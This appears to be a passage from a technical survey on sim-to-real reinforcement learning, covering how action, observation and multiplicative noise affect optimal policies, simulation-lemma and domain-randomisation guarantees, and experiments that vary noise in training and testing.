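Commercial tools offer more settings, but these can still be fixed numbers. In *Omniverse Isaac sim Sensor data*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user complained that the simulator's lidar data was "too stable to believe that it is real". The reply described settings for the mean and standard deviation of the error in the beam's angle, and another that adds an error to all points equally. None of these settings varies with the material the beam hits.

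Better models take work, and engineers have to repeat much of it for each device. Cai and colleagues needed 300 images for every combination of distance, angle and camera mode, and their model still assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next. They developed the model to train a four-legged robot that uses the camera to walk, but left open how much the more accurate noise would improve the policy on the real robot.

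## What theory says about training under noise

Cai and colleagues left open how much a more accurate noise model would improve a policy. Theory partly answers this by showing which kinds of noise change the best policy and how much a score in simulation can guarantee about a score in reality. Most of the exact results concern small or linear problems.

### Noise on actions and noise on observations

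When a motor carries out $\tilde{a}$ instead of the commanded action $a$, with probability density $\rho(\tilde{a} \mid a)$, Bordne and Biedenkapp say that the transition function "absorbs" the error. The agent still observes the true state, and that state and the command determine the probabilities of what happens next. The problem therefore stays fully observed, and the agent loses nothing by using only the current state.

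The best command may still change, because its value is now an average over the actions that the motor might carry out:

$$Q'(s, a) = \int_{\mathcal{A}} Q(s, \tilde{a})\, \rho(\tilde{a} \mid a)\, d\tilde{a}$$

Here $Q(s, \tilde{a})$ is the expected return after the motor has executed $\tilde{a}$. Suppose one torque earns 10 points, but only if the motor comes within 0.1 N·m of it, while another earns 8 points with a tolerance of 0.5 N·m. Without noise, the first is better. With Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1 N·m, the motor stays within the narrower tolerance 68 per cent of the time, so the first torque earns an average of 6.8 points and the second earns almost 8.

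All this assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones. A slowly drifting motor error is not, and the agent cannot see its current value, whereas under latency it can still store its own recent commands. Drift therefore makes the problem partially observed even though it affects only the motor.

Even when observation noise is white, the best policy generally needs memory or an estimate of the state that summarises what the agent has seen. Suppose an object is equally likely to be to the left or right of a gripper, and each sensor reading is independently correct 80 per cent of the time. A policy that reaches according to the latest reading succeeds 80 per cent of the time, however long it waits. A policy that remembers three readings and follows the majority succeeds in $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6$ per cent of attempts. If two readings agree, the probability that they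 are right is $0.8^2/(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)$, or about 94 per cent.

### A scalar example of caution

A system with a single number as its state shows exactly which noise makes the best policy more careful. Let $x$ be the distance from a target, and let the policy push back in proportion to it:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b_t\,u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t$$

The gain $k$ sets how strongly the policy reacts. The number $b_t$ is the strength of the action, with mean 1 and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The additive noise $w_t$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and both are independent from step to step. The cost is the expected square of $x$, summed over time, and pushing is free. With $a = 1$, the expected square after one step is

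$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_{t+1}^2 \mid x_t\right] = \left[(1-k)^2 + \sigma_b^2 k^2\right] x_t^2 + \sigma_w^2$$

The policy should minimise the bracket at every step, since a smaller expected square now also means lower costs later. If the action always has its nominal strength, $\sigma_b^2$ is zero, the bracket is $(1-k)^2$, and the best gain is 1. The additive noise is outside the bracket and adds the same amount to the expected square at each step whatever the gain, so the best gain remains 1 however strong that noise is.

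Now let the simulator redraw $b$ at every step with a variance of 0.25. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

$$-2(1-k) + 0.5k = 0, \qquad k = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.8$$

The error grows with the size of the push, which control engineers call multiplicative noise, so the policy now closes only 80 per cent of the distance on average. The general matrix formula in *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) gives the same value when there is no penalty on control.

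Uncertainty about how strongly the motor responds produces a more cautious policy, but white noise added to the simulated torque need not. Additive noise instead favours feedback over a memorised list of pushes. The two do equally well in a noise-free simulator, but with additive noise the squared error under a fixed list grows by $\sigma_w^2$ at every step, while feedback with a gain of 1 holds it at $\sigma_w^2$. This may partly explain why Valassakis and colleagues' random forces helped with transfer even though they resembled no particular physical error.

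Sensor noise shifts the caution to the estimate of the state. In a linear system with quadratic cost and additive Gaussian noise, the best policy computes the most accurate estimate it can and then acts as if that were the truth. If $w$ and the sensor error both have a variance of 1 and $b$ is fixed at 1, the best estimate is 0.62 times the latest reading. The gain on the estimate is still 1. (Earlier readings don't help in this particular system, because each push has already cancelled everything the agent knew about the distance.)

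Designing the controller and the estimator separately does not work when there is multiplicative noise. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) designs them together, and notes that a controller designed without accounting for multiplicative noise can be unstable.

For example, let $a = 2$ in the scalar system, so that an uncorrected error doubles at every step, as it might for a falling pole. A policy designed without accounting for the variation in $b$ uses a gain of 2. If $b$ has a variance of 0.25, the expected squared error is multiplied by $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$ at every step, so it never shrinks and any additive noise accumulates without limit. The best gain is 1.6, which multiplies the expected squared error by 0.8.

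If the variance of $b$ reaches one third, no gain works. *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (2014) recounts this as the uncertainty threshold principle, which says that above a certain variance nothing can keep the mean squared error under control in the long run. *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (2018) reproduces the effect numerically, with computed costs that grow towards infinity. An engineer who adds too much multiplicative noise to an unstable task may thus make it unsolvable for any policy, even if the real machine is easy to control.

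### Redrawing the strength at every step or once per episode

The result of 0.8 depends on drawing a new $b$ at every step. In domain randomisation, $b$ usually stays fixed for an episode. Suppose it is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which again gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Suppose also that there is no additive noise and that $a$ and the starting distance are both 1. The table gives the lowest expected cost in each situation.

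| Strength of the action | Policy | Best gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Any | $1/b$ | 1.00 |
| Fixed for the episode | With memory | 0.8, then $1/b$ | 1.20 |
| New at every step | With or without memory | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Fixed for the episode | Constant gain, no memory | 0.88 | 1.29 |

A policy with memory makes one careful push, works out the strength $b$ from the result and removes the remaining error with the second push. A policy with a constant gain repeats the same mistake at every step when $b$ is fixed, so it performs worse than when $b$ changes. Redrawing a parameter at every step therefore trains the policy to stay cautious, while holding it fixed rewards a policy that can identify it.

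*Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) notes that multiplicative noise can represent either real variation in the machine or the engineer's uncertainty about it. Under the second interpretation, engineers can use the noise as a design tool. *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) adds it deliberately to obtain controllers that stay stable when the real system differs from the model.

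### Where the linear result stops

Additive noise drops out of the choice of gain because the system is linear and the cost is quadratic. Near a cliff, a joint limit or an obstacle, this no longer holds. Suppose a robot should place a cup as close to a table's edge as possible, losing one point per centimetre of distance and 100 points if the cup falls. Without noise, it should aim for the edge. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the cup, the best margin $m$ satisfies

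$$1 = \frac{100}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The margin is 2.7 centimetres for a noise of 1 centimetre and 4.9 centimetres for a noise of 2 centimetres. Here purely additive white noise makes the policy more cautious, and the noise level matters a great deal.

*Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (2017) shows that the uncertainty threshold principle does not carry over to problems with control constraints, such as motor limits. Real robots have saturating motors, contacts and falls, so the scalar formulas can explain why a kind of noise has an effect, but they cannot give noise levels for a walking robot.

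### How much a simulated score guarantees

Given an error in the simulator, how wrong can the score of a policy be? The standard answer is the simulation lemma. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it for two decision processes that differ in their rewards by at most $\epsilon_R$ and in their transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_P$. The second difference is an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of all possible next states. For any policy that depends on the current state, the values in the two processes then satisfy

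$$\left| V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}} \right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P\right), \qquad V_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Take rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, correct rewards and a transition error of 0.01. The highest possible value is 100, and the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01 \times 100}{2 \times 0.01} = 49.5$$

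The lemma therefore allows a policy that scores 90 in simulation to score as little as 40.5 in reality. Choosing between policies is harder still, because the simulator may overrate one and underrate another. The policy that scores best in simulation could fall short of the best real policy by up to 99 points, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about the choice.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the loss from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100 steps. A wrong transition can put the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode, whereas a wrong reward affects only one step. A reward error of 0.01 would add only one point to the bound on the loss.

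Some of the looseness in the classical simulation lemma comes from its formula. For example, a robot might earn one point for each step it stays standing. In simulation it never falls, but in reality it has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling at each step and then stays down. The L1 error is 0.01, because the simulated and real probabilities of standing and of falling each differ by 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.99, the simulated value is 100 and the real value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.995) = 66.9$, a loss of 33.1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible bound of this kind and shows that the classical lemma is its linear approximation for small errors. The approximation is poor when the discount factor is close to 1.

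Even a tight bound would have to allow for this falling robot. At fifty steps a second, it stays up for only four seconds on average, so an L1 error of 0.01 is not small in practice. To guarantee better performance, an engineer needs to know where the errors occur and whether they lead to states from which the robot cannot recover. The survey's second version of the lemma uses the average error in the states visited by a data-collecting policy, but adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the data-collecting one.

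The L1 distance can also be as large for a small error as for a large one. If a deterministic simulator puts the elbow at 38.34 degrees and the real elbow moves to 38.35, the two distributions don't overlap and the L1 distance is 2, its maximum. Noise makes them overlap. If the simulator and the real robot have Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, the L1 distance is at most 0.01 when the means differ by at most 1/80 of that standard deviation. For robots with continuous states, a measure that accounts for how far apart the outcomes are is often more useful.

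### Training for the average, the tail or the worst case

Since a single simulator guarantees so little, engineers train on many variants. They must then decide how much the bad variants count. With $J_\xi(\theta)$ as the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in the variant $\xi$, three common objectives are

$$\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J_\xi(\theta)\right], \qquad \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J_\xi(\theta) \mid J_\xi(\theta) \le q_\alpha(\theta)\right], \qquad \max_\theta\, \min_\xi\, J_\xi(\theta)$$

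Ordinary domain randomisation uses the average on the left. The middle objective, the conditional value at risk, averages only over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of variants, those below the quantile $q_\alpha$. With 100 equally likely variants and $\alpha = 0.1$, training counts only the ten variants in which the current policy does worst. According to He and Xu, the EPOpt algorithm (2017) optimises this objective over an ensemble of models and adjusts the ensemble as recordings from the real machine arrive.

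The objective on the right defines a robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition function with a set and scores a policy by its performance under the worst member. Many versions let the worst transition differ for every state and action, which simplifies the computation but can combine faults that no single machine would have, such as a motor that is weak in one posture and too strong in the next. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning approximates the worst case by training a second agent to apply destabilising forces while the first learns to withstand them.

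In the scalar system, such protection improves the worst result by about 8 per cent and makes the average about 4 per cent worse. When $b$ is fixed at 0.5 or 1.5 and the controller has no memory, a gain of 0.88 gives the lowest average cost, 1.29. The cost is 1.46 when the motor is weak and 1.11 when it is strong. Worst-case training chooses a gain of 1, which gives a cost of 1.33 in both cases. Because there are only two equally likely variants, training on a tail of half or less is the same as worst-case training.

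The worst-case policy pushes harder than the average-case one here, because a weak motor is the greater danger. Caution means protecting against the bad variant, which can require more forceful movement. This caution goes too far if the range includes a dead motor, because every policy then scores equally badly in the worst case and the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. He and Xu judge that the conservatism of tail and adversarial training helps when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, and otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

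### Guarantees for uniform domain randomisation

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved bounds for training on the average. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ decision processes, one of which is exactly the real system. Training draws one at random, with equal probability, at the start of each episode. They assume that training finds the best possible policy with memory for this mixture, and measure its loss against the best policy for the real system:

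$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

Unlike the performance gap, this measure gives a policy that never moves a large loss if a good policy exists.

For an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $D$ is the diameter, a limit on the expected number of steps that the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. If every pair of variants also differs by a minimum amount in at least one state and action, the loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of $H$. The agent can then identify the real system and behave optimally from that point on.

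The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler one that tries informative actions and rules out variants that do not fit the results. Suppose the simpler policy loses at most $C$ in every variant. The trained policy has the highest average score, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its total loss over all $M$ variants is at most $MC$. In the worst case, all of that loss occurs on the real system, so the bound grows with the number of variants.

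Both policies need memory to work out which variant they are in. Chen and colleagues explain that without memory, a policy's loss may grow in proportion to the length of the episode. The loss can also grow that fast if the diameter has no limit. The diameter is limited for an arm that can always return to an earlier position, but not for a legged robot that cannot get up after a fall.

The bound describes how the loss grows with episode length, but is of little use for estimating the loss in a typical episode. With ten variants, a diameter of ten steps and a hidden constant of 1, it falls below the trivial bound $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at fifty steps a second. A better proof could not remove the square root, because Chen and colleagues also constructed cases in which any policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

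In practice, simulators draw friction or mass from a continuous range, so there are infinitely many variants. The theorem for this case no longer needs a draw that matches the real system exactly, but it divides the main term by the probability of drawing a variant close to the real system. Valassakis and colleagues randomised at least 31 parameters. If half of each range counted as close and the draws were independent, only one draw in about two billion would be close in all 31. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real system, but they also lower the probability of a close draw. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the true state, so they do not cover sensor noise.

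### Guarantees for randomisation fitted to recordings

Recordings from the real machine can narrow the range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that fits a Gaussian distribution $p_\phi$ over the simulator's parameters to $N$ recorded transitions, by maximising their likelihood:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\right]$$

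They proved that as recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. In the limit, no parameter randomisation remains, only the true model's per-step noise. This helps in Chen and colleagues' argument because the factor $M$ can be replaced by one over the probability that the distribution assigns to the real system. Once that probability exceeds one half, the factor is below 2, regardless of the initial number of variants. The convergence theorems do not give the number of recordings needed to reach that point.

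The main result assumes that the real system lies inside the simulated family and that its parameters can be identified from the recordings. For the elbow, recordings of the forearm coasting without torque determine only the ratio of friction to inertia. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the fit converges to the set of parameter values that cannot be distinguished using the recordings.

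If the real system lies outside the family, the fit settles on the distribution that explains the recordings best, and some error remains. Their proof then bounds the loss in reality by the loss in the fitted simulator plus

$$2H^2\,\Delta(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{fit}})$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest total variation distance, half the L1 distance. With $H = 100$ and an L1 error of 0.01, this penalty is 100 points, the whole range of possible scores. Like the simulation lemma, the bound remains valid when the simulator is wrong but soon becomes useless.

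Domain randomisation usually holds the parameters fixed for an episode, but the formula averages over them separately for each transition, as if the machine drew new ones at every step. The bound for a system outside the family also applies to a simulator that redraws them at every step. If the simulator leaves out real per-step noise, a wider spread of parameters can raise the likelihood of scattered recordings, so the fitted spread may partly compensate for the missing noise.

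### Guarantees for safety limits

A good average score can hide dangerous behaviour, so some tasks set a separate limit on an expected cost, such as the number of collisions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which domain randomisation breaks such a limit although every simulated variant is close to reality. In a version with round numbers, the more rewarding of two actions leads to a costly state with a probability of 60 per cent in every simulator, which is exactly the limit, and the other does so with a probability of 50 per cent. In reality, the probabilities are 70 and 60 per cent. Training picks the first action, which violates the limit in reality. More samples from the same simulators would not help, because they all underestimate the probability of reaching the costly state.

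SPiDR (short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization") adds a safety margin to the cost. As and colleagues first bound the real cost $C_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ of a policy:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D_W(P_\xi, P_{\text{real}})(s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the average cost in simulation. The second contains the Wasserstein distance $D_W$, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a prediction that is slightly off counts as a small error. The constant $L_C$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. The inner average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation. If the engineer adds the largest possible value of the second term to the cost during training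 and the policy still stays within the cost limit, it will also stay within the limit in reality.

The distance between the simulator and the real system is unknown in advance. SPiDR therefore simulates the same action in several variants of the simulator, measures the variance of the predicted next states, and multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$ to obtain the penalty. The policy learns to avoid situations where the variants' predictions differ. The variance also includes any white noise in the simulated transitions, so heavy noise injection raises the penalty even where all variants have the same dynamics.

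The guarantee from As and colleagues allows the real system to lie outside the simulated family, but it must be close. They assume a small Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real system and the mixture of all variants, so the mixture must be able to produce everything the real machine does. They also assume a bounded set of states and a minimum spread in the simulated predictions. Without this minimum, if all simulators were deterministic and made the same wrong prediction, the variance would be zero and the penalty would vanish.

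SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The Go1's limit concerned joints coming too close to the ends of their range. On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly violated it in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both. SPiDR's more careful policy also scored better on the car, because the other policy often overshot its target. On the Go1, the policy trained with RAMU, a robust method, followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR's policy completed all of them. These were small tests, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

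In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues trained policies on a simple model and tested them on one with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Ordinary domain randomisation remained unsafe even when they widened the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, because no throttle value can reproduce the tyre forces missing from the simple model.

The guarantee depends on a large enough $\lambda$, and simulation alone cannot show how large that is. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real machine with a high value, so that the first trial is the most cautious, then lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit, giving up some caution for better performance.

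## Simulation experiments that vary noise in training and testing

Theory describes the best possible policy for each kind of noise, but a learning algorithm may not find it. To see what training achieves, researchers train policies at several noise levels, test each policy at several levels, and arrange the scores in a grid. A full grid can require dozens of training runs and thousands of test episodes, which simulation makes practical.

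### Reading a grid of scores

The scalar system from the previous section gives a grid free of learning errors. The distance from the target starts at 1, and the policy tries to close a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at every step. The strength of its push varies randomly from step to step, with a mean of 1. Each row below uses the best gain for one training variance, and the entries are expected costs, so lower is better.

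| Variance in training | Gain | Cost at test variance 0 | Cost at test variance 0.25 | Cost at test variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 2.00 |

Each row shows how one policy performs as the test gets noisier. The entries within a column come from the same test, so comparing them shows whether training noise helped. In the column for variance 0, where the test has no noise, the policies trained with noise do 4 and 33 per cent worse than the one trained without it. In the column for variance 1, the policy trained without noise never settles and its cost grows without limit.

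The lowest cost in each column lies on the diagonal, where training and test noise match. This holds for any task if training finds the best policy for its own conditions, because no other policy of the same kind can do better under those conditions. If an experiment finds a better score off the diagonal, either training did not find the best policy or chance affected the scores.

### Cart-pole under five disturbances

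Glossop and colleagues ran such experiments on the cart-pole task in 2022, comparing four algorithms. Two were standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The other two were adversarial. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) uses a single opponent, which pushes the pole in this study, while RAP draws its opponent from a population.

The score for each step was $e^{-J}$, where $J$ is a weighted sum of squared deviations from the desired state and force, so a perfect step scored 1. The team averaged the score over 25 episodes of up to 250 steps, all from the same starting state. They divided by the actual length of each episode, so a run that ended early was not penalized for its missing steps. The scores may therefore understate how often the pole fell.

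The first experiments trained all policies without added disturbances, except for the adversaries in RARL and RAP. The tests used white noise, a sustained step, an impulse lasting two time steps, a sawtooth wave or a triangle wave. Each could be added to the observations or the force on the cart, or applied as a push on the pole.

Under white noise, the adversarially trained policies did about as well as the ordinary ones. RAP was slightly ahead when the noise affected the actions, and PPO was ahead under strong observation noise. All four tolerated white noise on actions and observations fairly well, and all four lost points steadily as random pushes on the pole grew stronger. Waves in the observations were far more damaging, and scores quickly dropped to zero. A wave changes little from one step to the next, so its errors push the cart the same way for many steps in a row, whereas errors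 from white noise partly cancel.

The team then trained PPO and RAP policies for a million steps, each at one level of white noise, and tested them across the full range of noise levels. Training without noise almost always gave the best score, even in noisy tests. Adding noise to the observations during training reduced the score to nearly zero. Noise on the actions made little difference, except at certain high levels where the score collapsed. Strong training noise helped under strong test noise only when the noise took the form of pushes on the pole, and the gain was small. The gain shrank further when PPO trained for up to two million steps, so too little training does not explain the result.

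A lack of memory cannot explain the collapse under observation noise either. Glossop and colleagues describe policies that turn the four current readings (position, angle and their rates of change) into a force, and mention no memory or stack of earlier readings. Memory could help a policy average out some white noise, but the policies trained without noise used the same four readings and still coped well with moderate noise in the tests. Policies that could handle noisy observations therefore existed, but training with noise failed to find them. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agent could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at the same time. The next section covers Bordne and Biedenkapp's 2026 study, which examines in more detail how noise disrupts learning.

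Action noise probably has a weak effect for the simpler reason that every PPO policy already trains with white action noise, even in a simulator that adds none. To explore, PPO samples each action at random from a distribution around the policy's mean action.

A further test varied the adversary's strength and measured the root-mean-square error. With a fairly strong adversary, RARL's error under random pushes was 8.1, compared with 20.1 for PPO, but without disturbances its error was 2.98, about 14 times PPO's 0.215. RARL's error without disturbances varied irregularly as the adversary grew stronger, from 0.53 to 4.74, then 2.98, then 6.85, which suggests that luck in training had a large influence.

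### Why studies rank action and observation noise differently

Glossop and colleagues conclude that policies are more sensitive to disturbances in observations and dynamics than to disturbances in actions, but their impulse tests gave a different order. An impulse in the observations had no significant effect on any policy, even at very high values, while an impulse in the force on the cart often caused the policy to lose control of the pole. One possible reason is that a policy can command only a limited force, so an extreme reading for two steps causes at most two strong pushes. An impulse added directly to the force has no such limit.

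The larger problem is that the two kinds of noise have no common unit. Suppose a policy pushes the cart back towards the centre with 50 newtons for every metre of distance. If the position sensor has an error $\varepsilon$, the commanded force is

$$u = -50\,(x + \varepsilon) = -50\,x - 50\,\varepsilon$$

A sensor error of 1 centimetre thus has the same effect as an actuator error of 0.5 newtons. An experiment that compares 1 centimetre of sensor noise with 1 newton of actuator noise would find the actuator noise twice as strong. With a gain of 100 newtons per metre, the two would be equally strong, and with a gain of 200, the sensor noise would be twice as strong. The ranking of the two noise sources therefore depends on the policy and on the noise levels the experimenter chose.

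The cart-pole has four readings in four different units. If the same policy also responds to tilt with 100 newtons per radian, an angle error of one degree adds 1.7 newtons, more than three times the effect of a one-centimetre error in position. For a neural network, the local slope acts as the gain for small errors, and it can differ from one state to the next.

Even noise levels given in the same unit may not be fairly comparable. In the tests by Glossop and colleagues, random forces on the cart with a standard deviation of 3 newtons raised PPO's error only from 0.215 to 0.264, while random pushes on the pole of at most 1 newton in each direction raised the error to 20.1. The cart has a mass of 1 kilogram and the pole only 0.1 kilograms, so a 1-newton push is about equal to the pole's weight.

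In *Reinforcement Learning Framework for Deep Brain Stimulation Study*, Krylov, Tachet and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a policy to reduce synchronised firing in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons. Such firing may cause some symptoms of diseases such as Parkinson's, which deep brain stimulation treats with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes. In some experiments, the team added white noise to the pulses or to the measured activity that the policy received as input.

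The policy that controls the neurons with pulses receives the last 250 measurements, so it can average out much of their white noise. It cannot average out an error in the pulse, which reaches all the neurons at once. Once the network is calm, the pulses have an amplitude of only about 0.01 in the model's units, so even action noise that small would be as large as the command. In such a task, action noise can easily do more harm than observation noise, even though the policy comes from the same algorithm as the cart-pole policy.

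Discrete actions can have a similar effect. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) presents a method that learns from both failed and successful attempts to reach a goal, and that still obtained a useful learning signal under sensor and actuator noise. In the paper's simpler navigation tasks, the policy scores each available move and takes the highest-scoring one. A small sensor error therefore affects the choice only if it changes which move scores highest, whereas an error in the executed movement always displaces the agent.

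To compare sensor and motor noise fairly, an experimenter could convert sensor errors into the force errors they cause in a given policy, or set both noise levels from measurements of one real machine. The second method would show which of that machine's errors matters more for the policy, but not whether sensors or motors are the greater problem in general.

### Noisy training with noise-free tests

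Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether noise during training helps an agent learn, for example by making its experience more varied. They tested agents only in noise-free environments. For training, they built wrappers, small programs around a simulator that alter what passes between it and the agent. The wrappers could add noise to observations or rewards, mix an observation with the previous one, set parts of it to zero, or end an episode early. They left out action noise because it changes the agent's output rather than the environment.

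They trained the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 on five MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional, two-legged runner) and Humanoid. They applied each of 15 disturbances at six rates, from 1 per cent of steps or episodes to all of them. This gave 90 settings for every task and algorithm, so they limited training to five runs per setting for SAC and TD3, and ten for PPO.

The largest gains are the best of 90 results, and the runs differed widely. SAC's average on HalfCheetah rose from 9,515 to 11,772 points (24 per cent), and PPO's average on Walker2d rose by 90 per cent. SAC's five HalfCheetah runs without noise had a standard deviation of 1,707 points, which gives their average a standard error of 763. If noise had no effect and every setting had the same spread, the highest of 90 averages would still exceed the true average by roughly 1,900 points, compared with the reported gain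 of 2,257.

SAC scored between 11,000 and 11,800 points on HalfCheetah under several very different disturbances. The disturbances may all have helped, but it is at least as plausible that one or two poor runs pulled down the noise-free average. On Humanoid, SAC averaged 4,072 points without noise, with a standard deviation of 1,913. Four good runs and one failure would produce figures like these.

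The results for reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 show the clearest sign of being due to chance. SAC earns about 9.5 points per step on HalfCheetah, so this noise changes a reward by about one part in ten thousand. Adding it to 5 per cent of steps appeared to improve SAC on all five tasks, by an average of 15.7 per cent, while adding it to 10 per cent of steps appeared to make TD3 worse on all five, by an average of 34 per cent. Noise this small can change the course of a training run, as a new random seed can, but it is hard to see how it could help an agent learn.

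The harm from large observation noise is much too big to be due to chance. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 at every step reduced SAC's score by 97 per cent on average, TD3's by 92 per cent and PPO's by 55 per cent. Applying it to only 1 per cent of steps reduced TD3's score by a third. The simulator's readings mix angles in radians with speeds, so a standard deviation of 1.0, which is 57 degrees for a joint angle, can be enormous for one reading and modest for another.

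SAC's average on HalfCheetah also dropped from 9,515 to −363 when it received the previous observation instead of the current one at every training step. Because the tests used current observations, this drop reflects both the difficulty of learning from late readings and the mismatch between training and testing. On Humanoid, replacing just 1 per cent of readings reduced SAC's average to 165, while TD3's rose from 4,801 to 5,252 under the same disturbance. A noise setting that works with one algorithm may therefore not be safe with another.

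All tests were free of noise, so these results do not show whether any of the policies became more robust. In the eight cases where observation noise gave the best results, it was usually far too weak to prepare a policy for a real sensor. In five of them, its size was 0.001, or 0.06 degrees for an angle.

### Noise-free training that wins in noisy tests

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) studied agents trained without added noise and tested with it. For each noisy game, they compared an agent trained in that game with one trained in the original game, testing both in the noisy version. The name comes from a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors, away from the wind, and then plays outside.

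They rebuilt the Atari games PacMan, Pong and Breakout on small grids, so that a program could list every state and the probability of every transition. With different layouts, noise levels and behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, they had 60 variants. To create noise, they altered the transition probabilities themselves:

$$T_\delta(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T(s' \mid s, a) + \delta_{s'}}{|\mathcal{S}| + \sum_{s''}\delta_{s''}}$$

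Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta$ is a Gaussian random number, redrawn before every game, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The noise gives transitions that the rules forbid a small probability, so a ghost or PacMan may suddenly appear somewhere else. If the program sets negative probabilities to zero, about 4 per cent of moves break the rules at a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 17 per cent at 0.5.

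Most agents used Q-learning or SARSA, which keep a table with a value for every action in every state. Bono and colleagues trained 500 of these agents per condition for 1,000 games each. In many of the variants, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in that game. The same happened in a PacMan experiment with DQN, where they trained 50 agents for 10,000 games each. Chance is an unlikely explanation in the comparisons with 500 agents per condition, although with that many agents, even a difference of a fifth of the spread between agents would be highly statistically significant.

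The kind of noise they used makes this result less surprising. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ the game jumps to a state drawn uniformly from all states, whatever the agent does. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s, a) = (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s') + \gamma V(s')\right] + \varepsilon\,c$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $c$ is the average of $r + \gamma V$ over all states. Since $c$ is the same for every action, the jumps give no direct reason to prefer one action to another. Their main effect is to make later rewards count less, roughly as if the discount factor had dropped from 0.9 to 0.86 at the lower noise level. The best policy for the original game is therefore nearly the best for the noisy game too, and the agent can learn it from cleaner experience.

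On a robot, noise often does change which action is best. In the earlier example of a cup near the edge of a table, a policy trained without noise would not learn to leave a margin, however long it trained. It would aim for the edge and drop the cup about half the time once noise appeared.

Bono and colleagues also found variants in which training in the noisy game was better. In the variants where the noise-free agents lost, the state-action pairs that the two groups of agents had tried differed more. This fits the tennis analogy, since a player who has never faced a smash indoors has not learned to return one. The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the noise-free agents' lead. As defined, these positive correlations would mean that the noise-free agents did better when exploration differed more. That contradicts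 the paper's other results, so the sign is probably a mistake.

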